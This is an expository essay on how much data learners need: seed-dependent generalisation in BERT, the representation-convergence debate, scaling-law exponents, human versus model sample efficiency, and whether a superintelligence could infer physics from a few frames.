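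But when the networks were meta-trained on moduli up to 20 and tested on moduli from 21 to 40, every architecture failed. Even with an example for every number from 0 to 99, the average squared error was above 50. A single step from random weights gave a lower error in every case. The LSTM, which had the smallest error on familiar moduli, had the largest on these. Its curves still resembled those for the moduli it was trained on, although the examples clearly pointed to a different one.

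Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with initial weights, except when a network has to go far beyond its earlier tasks. On this evidence, predicting how quickly a system will learn a new domain requires knowing not only its architecture but also what it trained on and how closely the new domain resembles that training. The remainder task shows that earlier data can make a network perform worse than one starting from random weights. It doesn't show how long the disadvantage lasts, because the meta-trained networks took only one step and might have recovered with more training.

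## Do networks that start differently end up alike as data grow?

James Betker had the impression that almost any network trained for long enough on a given dataset ends up at the same point. Researchers have checked claims like this by training one network many times on the same data and by comparing networks of different designs. Whether the networks turn out alike depends on what they compare.

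### One network, a hundred runs

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) added a small classifier to BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text. They then trained the combination 100 times on the same examples. Every run began with the same BERT weights and differed only in the classifier's initial weights and the order of the examples, both of which depended on a random seed.

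The task was to say whether one sentence follows from another. On new examples from the same source as the training data, every copy got between 83.6% and 84.8% right. On average, two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed to detect a shortcut, the assumption that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all of the second's words. It is usually right for ordinary text but often fails on the test pairs.

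| First sentence | Does this follow? | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse thanked the pilot. | The pilot thanked the nurse. (No) | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The nurse beside the pilot thanked the cook. | The cook thanked the pilot. (No) | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The nurse was thanked by the pilot. | The nurse thanked the pilot. (No) | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| The nurse was thanked by the pilot. | The pilot thanked the nurse. (Yes) | 99% | 100% | 100% |

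The sentences here are new examples of the types in the test. Guessing would score 50%, so a copy that scored 0% followed the shortcut every time. On the first two types, copies that were almost indistinguishable on familiar data behaved very differently. On the third type, all the copies agreed and were nearly always wrong, much as Ann and Bob agreed on 0.499 when their priors ruled out the truth.

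The training data evidently contained little evidence against the shortcut. If only one example in 10,000 distinguishes the shortcut from the correct rule, a million examples include about a hundred that do. McCoy and colleagues think many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, so the seed determines which one a network reaches. They suggest using either training data that cover more kinds of sentence or networks with stronger inductive biases.

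The influence of the random seed also depends on the network's architecture. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which they trained six types of network 100 times each on artificial data that fitted two rules equally well. Some types learned the same rule in every run, while others learned different rules in different runs.

More training on the same data may not bring such copies together. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes Juneja and colleagues' study of the 100 BERT copies. In a landscape where position represents the weights and height represents the training error, the copies that used the shortcut were in one basin and those that used grammar were in another. SGD mostly moves downhill, so a copy that has settled in one basin is unlikely to cross into the other.

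### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of patients' health. In each case, models that did equally well on the held-out data behaved differently under new conditions.

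More data of the same kind might seem to settle the matter eventually. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain why this is not guaranteed even for an exact Bayesian. They use a result by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, according to which the posterior favours the solution with the lower score on

n × loss + λ × log2(n)

In this formula, which leaves out smaller terms, n is the number of examples, the loss is in bits per example, and λ measures how complex the solution is. Suppose a shortcut's loss is 0.001 bits per example higher than the correct rule's, but its λ is lower by 10. The Bayesian will prefer the shortcut until she has seen about 174,000 examples, and the correct rule after that. If the two fit the training data equally well, the first term is the same for both, and more examples strengthen her preference for the simpler one. She may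 then be completely wrong about unfamiliar cases, and the data will contain no evidence of her mistake.

A Bayesian learner would reach the same conclusion each time, given enough examples. The 100 copies of BERT reached different conclusions, either because they were trained on too few informative examples or because SGD did not follow the posterior closely.

### Do larger networks vary less?

Two training runs can produce networks that are equally accurate over all possible examples but score differently on a test set of a few hundred. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this effect from real differences in accuracy, using 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT on recognising paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller network and 2.24 for the larger one. The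 paper estimates that with an unlimited test set, these figures would have been 0.21 and 2.08. The smaller network's runs were therefore nearly equal in overall accuracy, while the larger network's runs did differ, so greater size did not by itself make runs more alike.

Evidence from training language models from scratch is more favourable to convergence. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Apart from some outlying runs, training was highly consistent across seeds and sizes. But these models are tiny by current standards, and training a leading model a hundred times would be far too expensive. McCoy and colleagues also saw consistency on standard measures until they tested unfamiliar sentences.

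### Measuring whether two networks think alike

Researchers can compare networks with different designs by their internal representations, though not weight by weight. A representation is the list of numbers a network computes for an input at one of its layers. Two networks may compute different numbers for the same inputs and still represent the same ones as similar.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different goals, on different data and even on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. In their main test, they gave pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each picture and its caption, they listed the ten nearest neighbours according to each model.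 The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share, so a score of 1 means that the lists are always identical.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, the models that could do more tasks were also more alike. But the highest score between language and vision was 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. With the 1,024 items in the test, chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise, or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

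"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation. And networks are biased toward simple solutions, which further narrows the range of representations they learn.

They also prove convergence in an idealised world. Their learner is trained to tell pairs of things that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data and perfect training, the similarity it assigns to two things equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than chance predicts. If umbrellas and puddles appear together eight times as often as chance predicts, their similarity is log2(8), or 3 bits, plus the constant. If captions preserve everything in the pictures, words and pictures have the same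 co-occurrences, so learners trained on either arrive at the same similarities.

Real captions leave out most of a picture. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that two models can't converge completely if they have access to different information, and they found more agreement when captions were more detailed. Their argument covers systems optimised to do well on many tasks, and they say that special-purpose systems might not converge. They also say that robotics has not yet shown the same trend.

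### How much of the agreement survives scrutiny?

Larger networks may score as more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two such reasons. First, some measures give a positive score even to unrelated representations, and that score rises with the length of the lists of numbers that make up the representations. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report only the best match, so more layers give more chances of a high score by luck. With 24 layers in one network and 32 in the other, the reported score is the highest of 768.

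Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, then repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. They counted only the part of the original score that exceeded what shuffling usually produced. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models.

Linear CKA compares networks using the similarities between all pairs of items at once. After the correction, its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

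Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned the comparison of nearest neighbours in *Back into Plato's Cave*. Among only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, because nothing closer is available. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or less than one shared neighbour for every ten items. In the larger collection, a vision model might find cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car.

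Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data stayed much more similar in the larger collections, with scores between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between vision and language models also remained stable when the researchers enlarged the neighbourhoods in proportion, to 1% of the collection. So the two kinds of model grouped items into similar broad categories but differed in which items they placed together within them. Longer captions increased the overlap only up to about 100–250 words.

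Koepke and colleagues also used 55 language models to check whether the trend had continued. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, newer models had improved but had not moved closer to the vision model as the older trend predicted. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than the newer models' average did. On two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued.

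Two later papers dispute how to interpret these results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues had compared a measure of nearby relationships with a measure of overall distances, so the two differed both in scope and in whether they used distances. To measure overall relationships without comparing distances, You, Jang and colleagues linked all the items into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then checked which links two models shared. This agreement also survived the correction and generally rose with the models' capacity. Requiring the lengths of the links to match as well weakened the agreement and flattened the trend.

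Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly duplicated the old one. They also found that the correction for lucky matches can remove a trend. In one family of language models, it turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the corrected CKA trend kept its original direction. They conclude that convergence in overall distances remains an open question.

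They also study repeated training of the same kind of model. For a simple network that compresses and reconstructs its input, they prove that the training procedure determines whether distances agree between runs. For another simple model, they prove that two training goals can produce different distances that rank in the same order. Tests on these models confirmed the main predictions, but results from trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions contradicted several of those predictions.

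The measurements disagree less than the papers' titles suggest. Vision and language models share broad categories, and models trained on the same kind of data share much more. Most of the argument is about how much similarity should count as convergence. For predictions about learning, a bigger limitation is that these studies don't isolate the effect of data. They mainly rank models by size or ability, which usually increase with training data and computation. They also don't measure how much data each model needed to become similar to the others. Huh and colleagues say that even if scale is sufficient for convergence, some methods can use it more efficiently than others.

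### Learning speed as a power law

Scaling laws describe that efficiency. They are formulas fitted to experiments in which researchers train networks on larger and larger amounts of data and measure the loss on new examples. Over a wide range, the results often fit

loss = irreducible loss + A × n^(−α)

The irreducible loss remains even with unlimited data, for instance because the next word in a text is partly unpredictable. The rest, the reducible loss, falls as a power of the number of examples, n. The exponent α determines how fast it falls, and the constant A sets its level.

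With an exponent of 0.1, halving the reducible loss takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as much data. Even small differences between learners take much more data to close. Suppose two learners have the same exponent and irreducible loss, but the second learner's reducible loss is 10% higher at every amount of data. To match the first, the second has to cut its reducible loss by a factor of 1.1, which takes 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times as much data.

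The table sets the first learner's reducible loss at 1 bit after a million examples. The last column is for a third learner that is 1.6 million examples behind the first, like a learner whose poor prior delays it by a fixed number of examples.

| First learner's examples | First learner's reducible loss | Second learner's, same data | Gap | Examples the second needs to match | Examples the delayed learner needs |
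|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.000 | 1.100 | 0.100 | 2.6 million | 2.6 million |
| 1 billion | 0.501 | 0.551 | 0.050 | 2.6 billion | 1.0016 billion |
| 1 trillion | 0.251 | 0.276 | 0.025 | 2.6 trillion | 1.0000016 trillion |

The first two learners converge in loss, since the gap between them shrinks towards zero. But because they differ in the constant A, the second always needs 2.6 times as many examples to reach the same loss, and the number of extra examples grows from 1.6 million to 1.6 trillion. The delayed learner also starts out needing 2.6 times as many, but because its delay is fixed, this handicap washes out, falling below 0.2% by a billion examples.

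A learner with a higher constant needs more data to reach the same loss, and the gap is larger when the exponent is smaller, meaning that loss falls more slowly as data grows. If its reducible loss is 10% higher for the same amount of data, it needs about 1.3 times as much data when the exponent is 0.35 and about 3.9 times as much when it is 0.07.

A difference in exponents is more serious. Suppose two learners have the same reducible loss after a million examples, but one has an exponent of 0.10 and the other 0.12. The faster learner needs only about a third as many examples to match the slower one's loss at a billion examples, and only a tenth as many to match its loss at a trillion. The faster learner's advantage keeps growing as long as the power laws hold, as it did for the learners whose priors expected curves of different smoothness.

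### Does architecture change the exponent?

Hestness and colleagues reported an early large comparison in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on datasets of increasing size. Error fell as a power law in dataset size, with exponents mostly between about 0.07 and 0.35, depending on the task. Better models lowered the error but did not appear to change the exponent. If that is generally true, one architecture needs a constant multiple of the data another needs to reach the same error on a task. A forecaster could then predict the shape of a system's learning curve from the task alone, but would need to know the architecture to predict when the system would reach a given level of error.

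Later comparisons found larger effects. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay and colleagues (2022) compared ten architectures at a range of sizes and found that they scale differently and that the best one at one size may not be the best at another. The order could not change if every architecture followed a power law with the same exponent and irreducible loss. However, their scaling curves were for model size and computation, so the curves don't directly show how many times more data one architecture needs than another.

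Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, also measured computation. They found that LSTMs and transformers have different exponents when each splits its computation optimally between model size and data. The benefit of many other improvements to language models changed little with scale. This suggests that most design changes affect the constant, while a few affect the exponent as well. Comparisons that include only variants of a successful design could easily miss the changes that affect the exponent.

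Small differences in exponents are also hard to detect. Two learners that start with the same reducible loss but have exponents of 0.100 and 0.105 will differ in that loss by only 3.5% after a thousandfold increase in data. An experimenter could reasonably treat their exponents as equal. But if the power laws continue to a billionfold increase, the learner with the smaller exponent will need about 2.7 times as much data as the other to reach the same loss.

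Even an exact scaling law would predict only the average loss on data like the training data. The 100 copies of BERT had the same architecture and training examples, and their accuracy on sentences like those examples differed by at most 1.2 percentage points. You couldn't tell from those scores which copies had learned to distinguish "the nurse thanked the pilot" from "the pilot thanked the nurse."

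## How little data could a superintelligence need?

If one learner needs only three frames of video, another that needs a million times as much data may still learn quickly, because three million frames are little more than a day of footage. If a superintelligence could learn any subject from so few observations, differences between learners would hardly matter in practice. The best-known claim of this kind comes from Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008).

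In Yudkowsky's story, people on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 see stars brighten and dim, one each second. After about seven weeks they have 4.2 million bits, which they come to treat as a picture of a world with different physics. Another picture arrives every ten years. The third forces them to revise their theory, the fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, and might do so from the first if it could also see how a blade of grass bends.

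Yudkowsky claims only that general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps less probable than Newton's theory. Being under consideration must mean more than having a positive probability, since every computable theory has one under a universal prior, but he doesn't say how much more.

### What the frames contain

Yudkowsky accepts that data limit what anyone can learn. He says each additional bit of observation can, on average, eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. That limit still allows a learner to learn a lot from little data. In a later debate about the claim, one commenter guessed that a program for general relativity would take less than a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, while a few images can contain millions of bits.

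But most of those bits may have nothing to do with gravity, as the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal argued in 2023. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on is no more informative than the same shot from a toy camera. titotal grants that two frames of a slowly turning apple might reveal solid objects in three dimensions, and that a third might reveal acceleration. After that, each frame adds less, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

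In Newton's theory, all masses attract one another, which is much harder to see. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds (titotal's own figure is about a tenth of this). A gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times harder than this attraction does. On video the apples fall side by side, which taken alone counts against the idea that masses attract. To keep that idea, the learner has to suppose an unseen object about 10^25 times as massive as an apple. One commenter replied that a superintelligence would be unlikely to assume that the world ends at the edge of the picture. Even so, it would be simpler to suppose that things just accelerate downwards, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

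The frames don't help a learner choose between Newton's and Einstein's theories. Near the ground, the two theories' predictions for the apple differ by less than one part in a billion, and a learner who doesn't know the Earth's mass would attribute even that difference to slightly stronger gravity. The likelihood ratio is therefore almost exactly 1, and the odds between the theories barely move from the prior odds. titotal notes that the evidence favouring Einstein came from Mercury's orbit and from starlight bending near the Sun.

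titotal was arguing against a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's, namely that Newton's theory would be near the top of the learner's list after three frames, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. Merely inventing the equations doesn't count for titotal, since a monkey at a typewriter could do that. The objections succeed against the stronger claim. They leave open whether general relativity might be somewhere on a very long list.

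### Short programs or fast ones

Since the frames can't separate the two theories, the online debate turned to which one a good prior would favour. titotal thought Newton's theory was clearly simpler, because it takes fewer symbols to write and less work to compute. A commenter replied that this confuses a simplicity prior, such as Solomonoff's, with a speed prior, which penalises a program for its running time as well as its length. In one version, each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the penalty.

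Suppose one program is 100 bits long and takes 2^50 steps to make a prediction, while another is 120 bits long and takes 2^20 steps. The simplicity prior favours the first by 20 bits. The speed prior also counts running time, which brings the totals to 150 bits for the first and 140 for the second, so it favours the second by 10 bits. General relativity might be like the first program, because its equations are compact for someone who already knows the geometry of curved spaces but very laborious to solve.

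The two sides moved closer together. titotal conceded that general relativity might be the simplest theory for someone who knew all the physics Einstein knew, though not for a learner with three frames, and the commenter declined to defend the three-frame claim. Either kind of prior seems to favour the bare rule that apples accelerate downwards at a constant rate over both theories, and the rule fits the frames equally well. Another commenter pointed out that the learner must also describe the camera, the apple and the planet, which could take far more bits than the laws of physics. The learner might then prefer laws that are wrong and more complicated, if they shortened the rest of the description.

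### What the learner already knows

Yudkowsky supports his claim mainly with the way Einstein found general relativity. In *Einstein's Speed*, he says that Einstein had almost no experimental data to go on and used Mercury's orbit only as a final check. Einstein began with the idea that nobody in a closed room should be able to tell whether the room or the rest of the universe is accelerating. He also required the new theory to fit special relativity and to conserve energy and momentum. On Yudkowsky's account, Einstein had a prior over the general character of physical laws and had updated it on the laws physicists already knew. That narrowed the possible laws of gravity so much that he needed very little direct evidence to choose one.

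This explains well how a learner can get so much from so little, but it means that Einstein's data came mostly from elsewhere. The equations for electricity and light that he relied on summarised decades of experiments. The learner with the webcam has neither the equations nor the experiments. Even the people in the story bring a whole civilisation's mathematics and physics to their first picture. titotal's example of an accelerating spaceship shows how much this background matters. Einstein could use the fact that acceleration feels like gravity as a clue to what gravity is, but for a learner with three frames and no physics, the spaceship is just one more hypothesis that fits.

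*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by a computer scientist who writes under a pseudonym, distinguishes what the data contain from what a learner can work out from them. If a man says that he has three siblings, the first male and the second female, no intelligence could deduce the sex of the third. A map of two hundred cities does contain the shortest route through them, but trying every route would take far too long, as would trying every key to a good cipher. Specialised programs can still solve many route problems of this size exactly, so how much a learner gets from its data depends heavily on its methods.

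The essay then argues that a superintelligence with no knowledge of the world is mathematically impossible, because learners infer things quickly only by reusing what they have already learned, and a helpful inductive bias is itself knowledge that has to come from somewhere. The essay doesn't prove this, and its author admits that "fast" has no precise definition here. The argument also doesn't rule out a superintelligence that has read every physics textbook before it sees the apple. That system would already know about general relativity and wouldn't need to infer it from the apple.

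### Words heard and words read

A more practical comparison is between people and existing AI systems. In June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that someone who takes in 2,000 words an hour will have encountered about 200 million words by adulthood. Companies train leading language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Patel calls this "close to a million fold difference", but that fits only the top of the range. A millionfold difference would take 200 trillion tokens, and ten trillion is only 50,000 times 200 million.

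Other estimates differ widely. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares the 100 million words a child encounters by age 13 with the 15 trillion tokens used for the 2024 model Llama 3. It puts the gap at three to four orders of magnitude, but its own figures give more than five. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, give 1.4 billion tokens as a generous upper estimate for ten years of human life.

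| Human estimate | Human exposure | Model's training text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, birth to adulthood | 200 million words | 10 trillion tokens | 50,000 |
| Patel, birth to adulthood | 200 million words | 100 trillion tokens | 500,000 |
| *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, to age 13 | 100 million words | 15 trillion tokens | 150,000 |
| Lee and colleagues, ten years | 1.4 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens | 11,000 |

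Patel makes a similar comparison for driving. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Even if all 16 earlier years count as training, he says, the teenager has used at least a thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars. By the spring of 2026, Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised software. At 30 miles an hour, that would take about 3,600 times the waking hours in 16 years, though Tesla won't have trained on every mile. Waymo's 200 million miles would take only about 70 times those waking hours, so Patel's figure holds for Waymo only if its billions of simulated miles count too.

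### Evolution as earlier training

Samuel Knoche argues in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) that most such comparisons are unfair. The teenager has had about two decades of general training before the first driving lesson, while a network often starts from random weights. Knoche cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues in which people finished a simple video game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised objects such as ladders and spikes, people took more than 20 minutes. Most of these disguises barely affected a learning program that played a related game, because it had no prior knowledge of the objects.

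Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose views Knoche discusses, replied that the gap remains even in a fair comparison. Nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it 18 years of videos, games and books, add 30 hours of driving, and get a competent driver. Knoche blames this partly on the small computers in cars, which limit network size. He sees about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

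Evolution may have supplied some of the preparation, but the genome limits how much. Patel gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but its 3 billion or so base pairs, at two bits each, come to only 750 megabytes. Leading models take up terabytes, so the genome can't contain anything like the weights of a trained network. Patel thinks evolution instead found good settings for the learning process and good internal measures of success. Knoche gives curiosity as an example. Programs rewarded for novelty have learned Atari games in which points are too rare to learn from.

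In principle, a learner could make up for an inheritance of this size. Suppose 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits, were enough to describe how a newborn learns. A learner with a universal prior would then lose at most about 6 billion bits more than the newborn, however long both went on predicting. If it lost an extra bit on every word, it would reach that limit after 6 billion words, far fewer than companies now train on. But if it lost only an extra thousandth of a bit per word, the disadvantage could last for 6 trillion words. Real networks have no such guarantee. A genome also needs a cell and a womb to turn it into a person, and describing those would add to the total.

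### Could size explain the gap?

The brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, or connections between neurons. Knoche takes this to be about 15 times the number of weights in one of the largest current models, whose true size is only a rumour. Since larger networks tend to be more sample-efficient, size might explain part of the gap. Patel replies that it can't explain much, and he bases this on a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

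loss = irreducible loss + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. When a developer divides a fixed amount of computation optimally between them, the term with N is about 0.82 times the term with D. An infinitely large network would remove the first term, so the second could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. With an exponent of 0.28, that reduces the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. Even the smallest ratio in the table is more than a thousand times larger than this reduction.

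Patel infers that people are on a different scaling curve. The formula gives him some support, but Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to networks of one general design, trained on most of their text only once. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, suggests that a different way of training could matter more. He proposes that brains are extremely large networks that learn in very big steps from small, varied and carefully filtered datasets. The scaling law neither confirms nor excludes this hypothesis.

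### What counts as a sample?

The ratios in the table are based on word counts, but children also see and touch the things that words describe. Knoche estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2.4 × 10^15 bits by the age of 12. That is 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. Measured in bits, a child therefore gets considerably more data than a language model, despite getting far fewer words.

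Patel answers that blind people and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is strong evidence that most of the extra sensory data isn't necessary for general intelligence. It doesn't show that a learner could do without any senses, because blind people can still hear and touch.

Repetition makes the count even less clear. According to Knoche, training a model on the same text up to four times lowers its loss almost as much as training it on an equal amount of new text. Companies have had little reason to repeat text while new text was cheap. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) cautions that reading a new passage, repeating an old one and rewording it may not be equally good ways to learn, even though all three use up the training budget.

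Some useful training data doesn't come from the world. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), another paper that Knoche describes, first trains a language model on patterns from grids of cells that change according to simple rules. After training on about 160 million tokens of these patterns, the model learned from real text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. It gained more from the patterns than from 1.6 billion tokens of extra web text. The patterns contain no facts, so they must have improved the model's starting point.

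EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program by Wang and colleagues, learns to predict how a video game will respond to its actions, then uses those predictions to plan and to relearn from old play. After the equivalent of two hours of real play, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. On one of the others, a detective game with rare rewards, it scored 100 while people scored about 70,000. If only real play counts as data, the program is about as efficient as a person on many of these games, but it needs a great deal of computation per minute of play.

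Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving a network only what one child has heard. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained language models on transcripts of videos recorded with individual children between 6 and 36 months old. The models improved acceptably on grammar as the data grew, but improved less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text. Results also varied substantially from one child's data to another's. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that with so little text, what a model learns still depends largely on its architecture, optimiser and initial weights.

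### The cost of one more skill

Patel argues that even if evolution and childhood explained why a network needs trillions of tokens at first, they wouldn't explain why it needs so much data for each further skill. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but AI companies, he says, hire at least hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in training makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. This is Patel's best argument, because both learners it compares have already had a general education. But his evidence is job advertisements and the revenue of the firms that supply the data, and he doesn't measure how much data each kind of learner would need for the same skill.

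Knoche points out that a trained model can also learn from its prompt, the text a user gives it, without any change to its weights. It can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example, or use new software correctly after reading the instructions once. Lee and colleagues agree that models learn far more efficiently this way than in their initial training, but say they still learn substantially less efficiently than humans do.

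Recent experiments suggest where some of that gap lies. In the number game, players see one or more numbers that fit a hidden rule and judge which others fit it too. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) found that people generalised from a single example much as a Bayesian model does, while GPT rarely went beyond the number it had seen and needed several examples to generalise. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared models with 50 people in a game where players chose what evidence to collect. Models that reasoned at length matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but did worse at collecting evidence.

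Other tests had similar results. On *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a set of new text games with hidden rules, people tried more varied strategies than models did, and the best human players scored higher than any model. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), GPT-5 did better than people while learning, but its performance dropped sharply when it was tested on what it had learned. If models are now weakest at choosing what to observe, a comparison that gives every learner the same data would understate the differences between them.

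A stronger model may score higher on a test of learning because it learns more efficiently or because it knew more at the start. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) is designed to separate the two explanations with tasks from six domains, each with a hidden structure that a model can't know from its initial training. A model's results should then improve only if it makes good use of the tasks it has already seen.

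Lee and colleagues isolate the effect of one design change. Their model has 1.2 billion weights and periodically goes back over the last stretch of text before it reads on, a process they call sleep. To predict unfamiliar computer code equally well, an ordinary version needed 2.1 times as much text as the model with one extra pass, and 2.4 times as much as the model with three. The extra passes made training take two to four times as much computation. The ordinary version predicted better at the very start of a text, because it relied more on what it had stored in its weights, so which model predicts better depends on how much of the text they have read.

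That factor of 2.4 separates two networks that are nearly identical and trained on the same text. The factor of at least 10,000 between a language model and a child reflects differences in design, size, senses and earlier experience, and nobody has yet worked out how much each contributes. A forecaster who knows only that a system is highly capable can't tell where in that range its data needs will fall.

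## In which domains would differences between learners affect speed?

The third premise of the argument about superintelligence is that the system would have enough data in every domain that matters. The history of AI research gives this premise some support.

### The case for ignoring the differences

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more and more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In 1997 a machine that relied on massive search beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same pattern followed in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods that drew on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that as computation gets cheaper, methods that can use more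 of it keep improving, while built-in knowledge helps at first but later holds progress back.

If this pattern continues, a head start from built-in knowledge won't last. *Nurturing Superintelligence*, a blog post, makes the stronger claim that weaker assumptions always outperform stronger ones given enough data and computation. On this view, humans needed strong assumptions only because our ancestors had to survive while they learned, and an AI system under human protection doesn't need them.

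*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* presents a theorem about an ideal learner with a universal prior and access to all existing information. A rival can outpredict this learner only to the extent that the rival's own code contains further information about the data. Access matters a great deal. For example, the words "text of *Hamlet*" specify the whole play for someone who owns a copy, but someone without one needs every line. A superintelligence that had read nearly everything people have written would be like the owner of the copy, and few specialised systems would know much that it didn't.

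All three arguments are about the long run. Sutton grants that building in knowledge always helps in the short term. *Nurturing Superintelligence* attributes human assumptions to a shortage of time and data, the conditions in which starting points matter most. The ideal learner in the theorem needs unlimited computation, and according to the paper, specialised methods with background information can have a large advantage over an ordinary universal prior. Sutton's examples also come from domains where data are plentiful. A computer can play as many games of chess as needed, and people record speech and take photographs in enormous quantities.

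### Built-in knowledge that keeps its value

Some built-in knowledge becomes more valuable as data grow. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. If you rotate a molecule, the forces rotate with it. An equivariant network has this rule built into its architecture, while an ordinary network has to learn it.

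One study compared four architectures on up to 34 million molecules. When data were the limiting factor, the error fell as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent of 0.31 for the ordinary network and 0.75 for the network with the most detailed treatment of rotation. At those rates, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 1,700 times as much data for the first network and 22 times for the second. Training the ordinary network on rotated copies of the molecules stopped it from overfitting but didn't make it scale any better with computation.

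*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller difference for interacting solid objects. Ordinary networks could match the data efficiency of equivariant ones if they trained for long enough on transformed copies of the data, but the equivariant networks did better at every computing budget. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) reports that equivariance in fluid simulation helps most when networks are small and data are scarce, though one equivariant model did worse than its ordinary counterparts at every amount of data.

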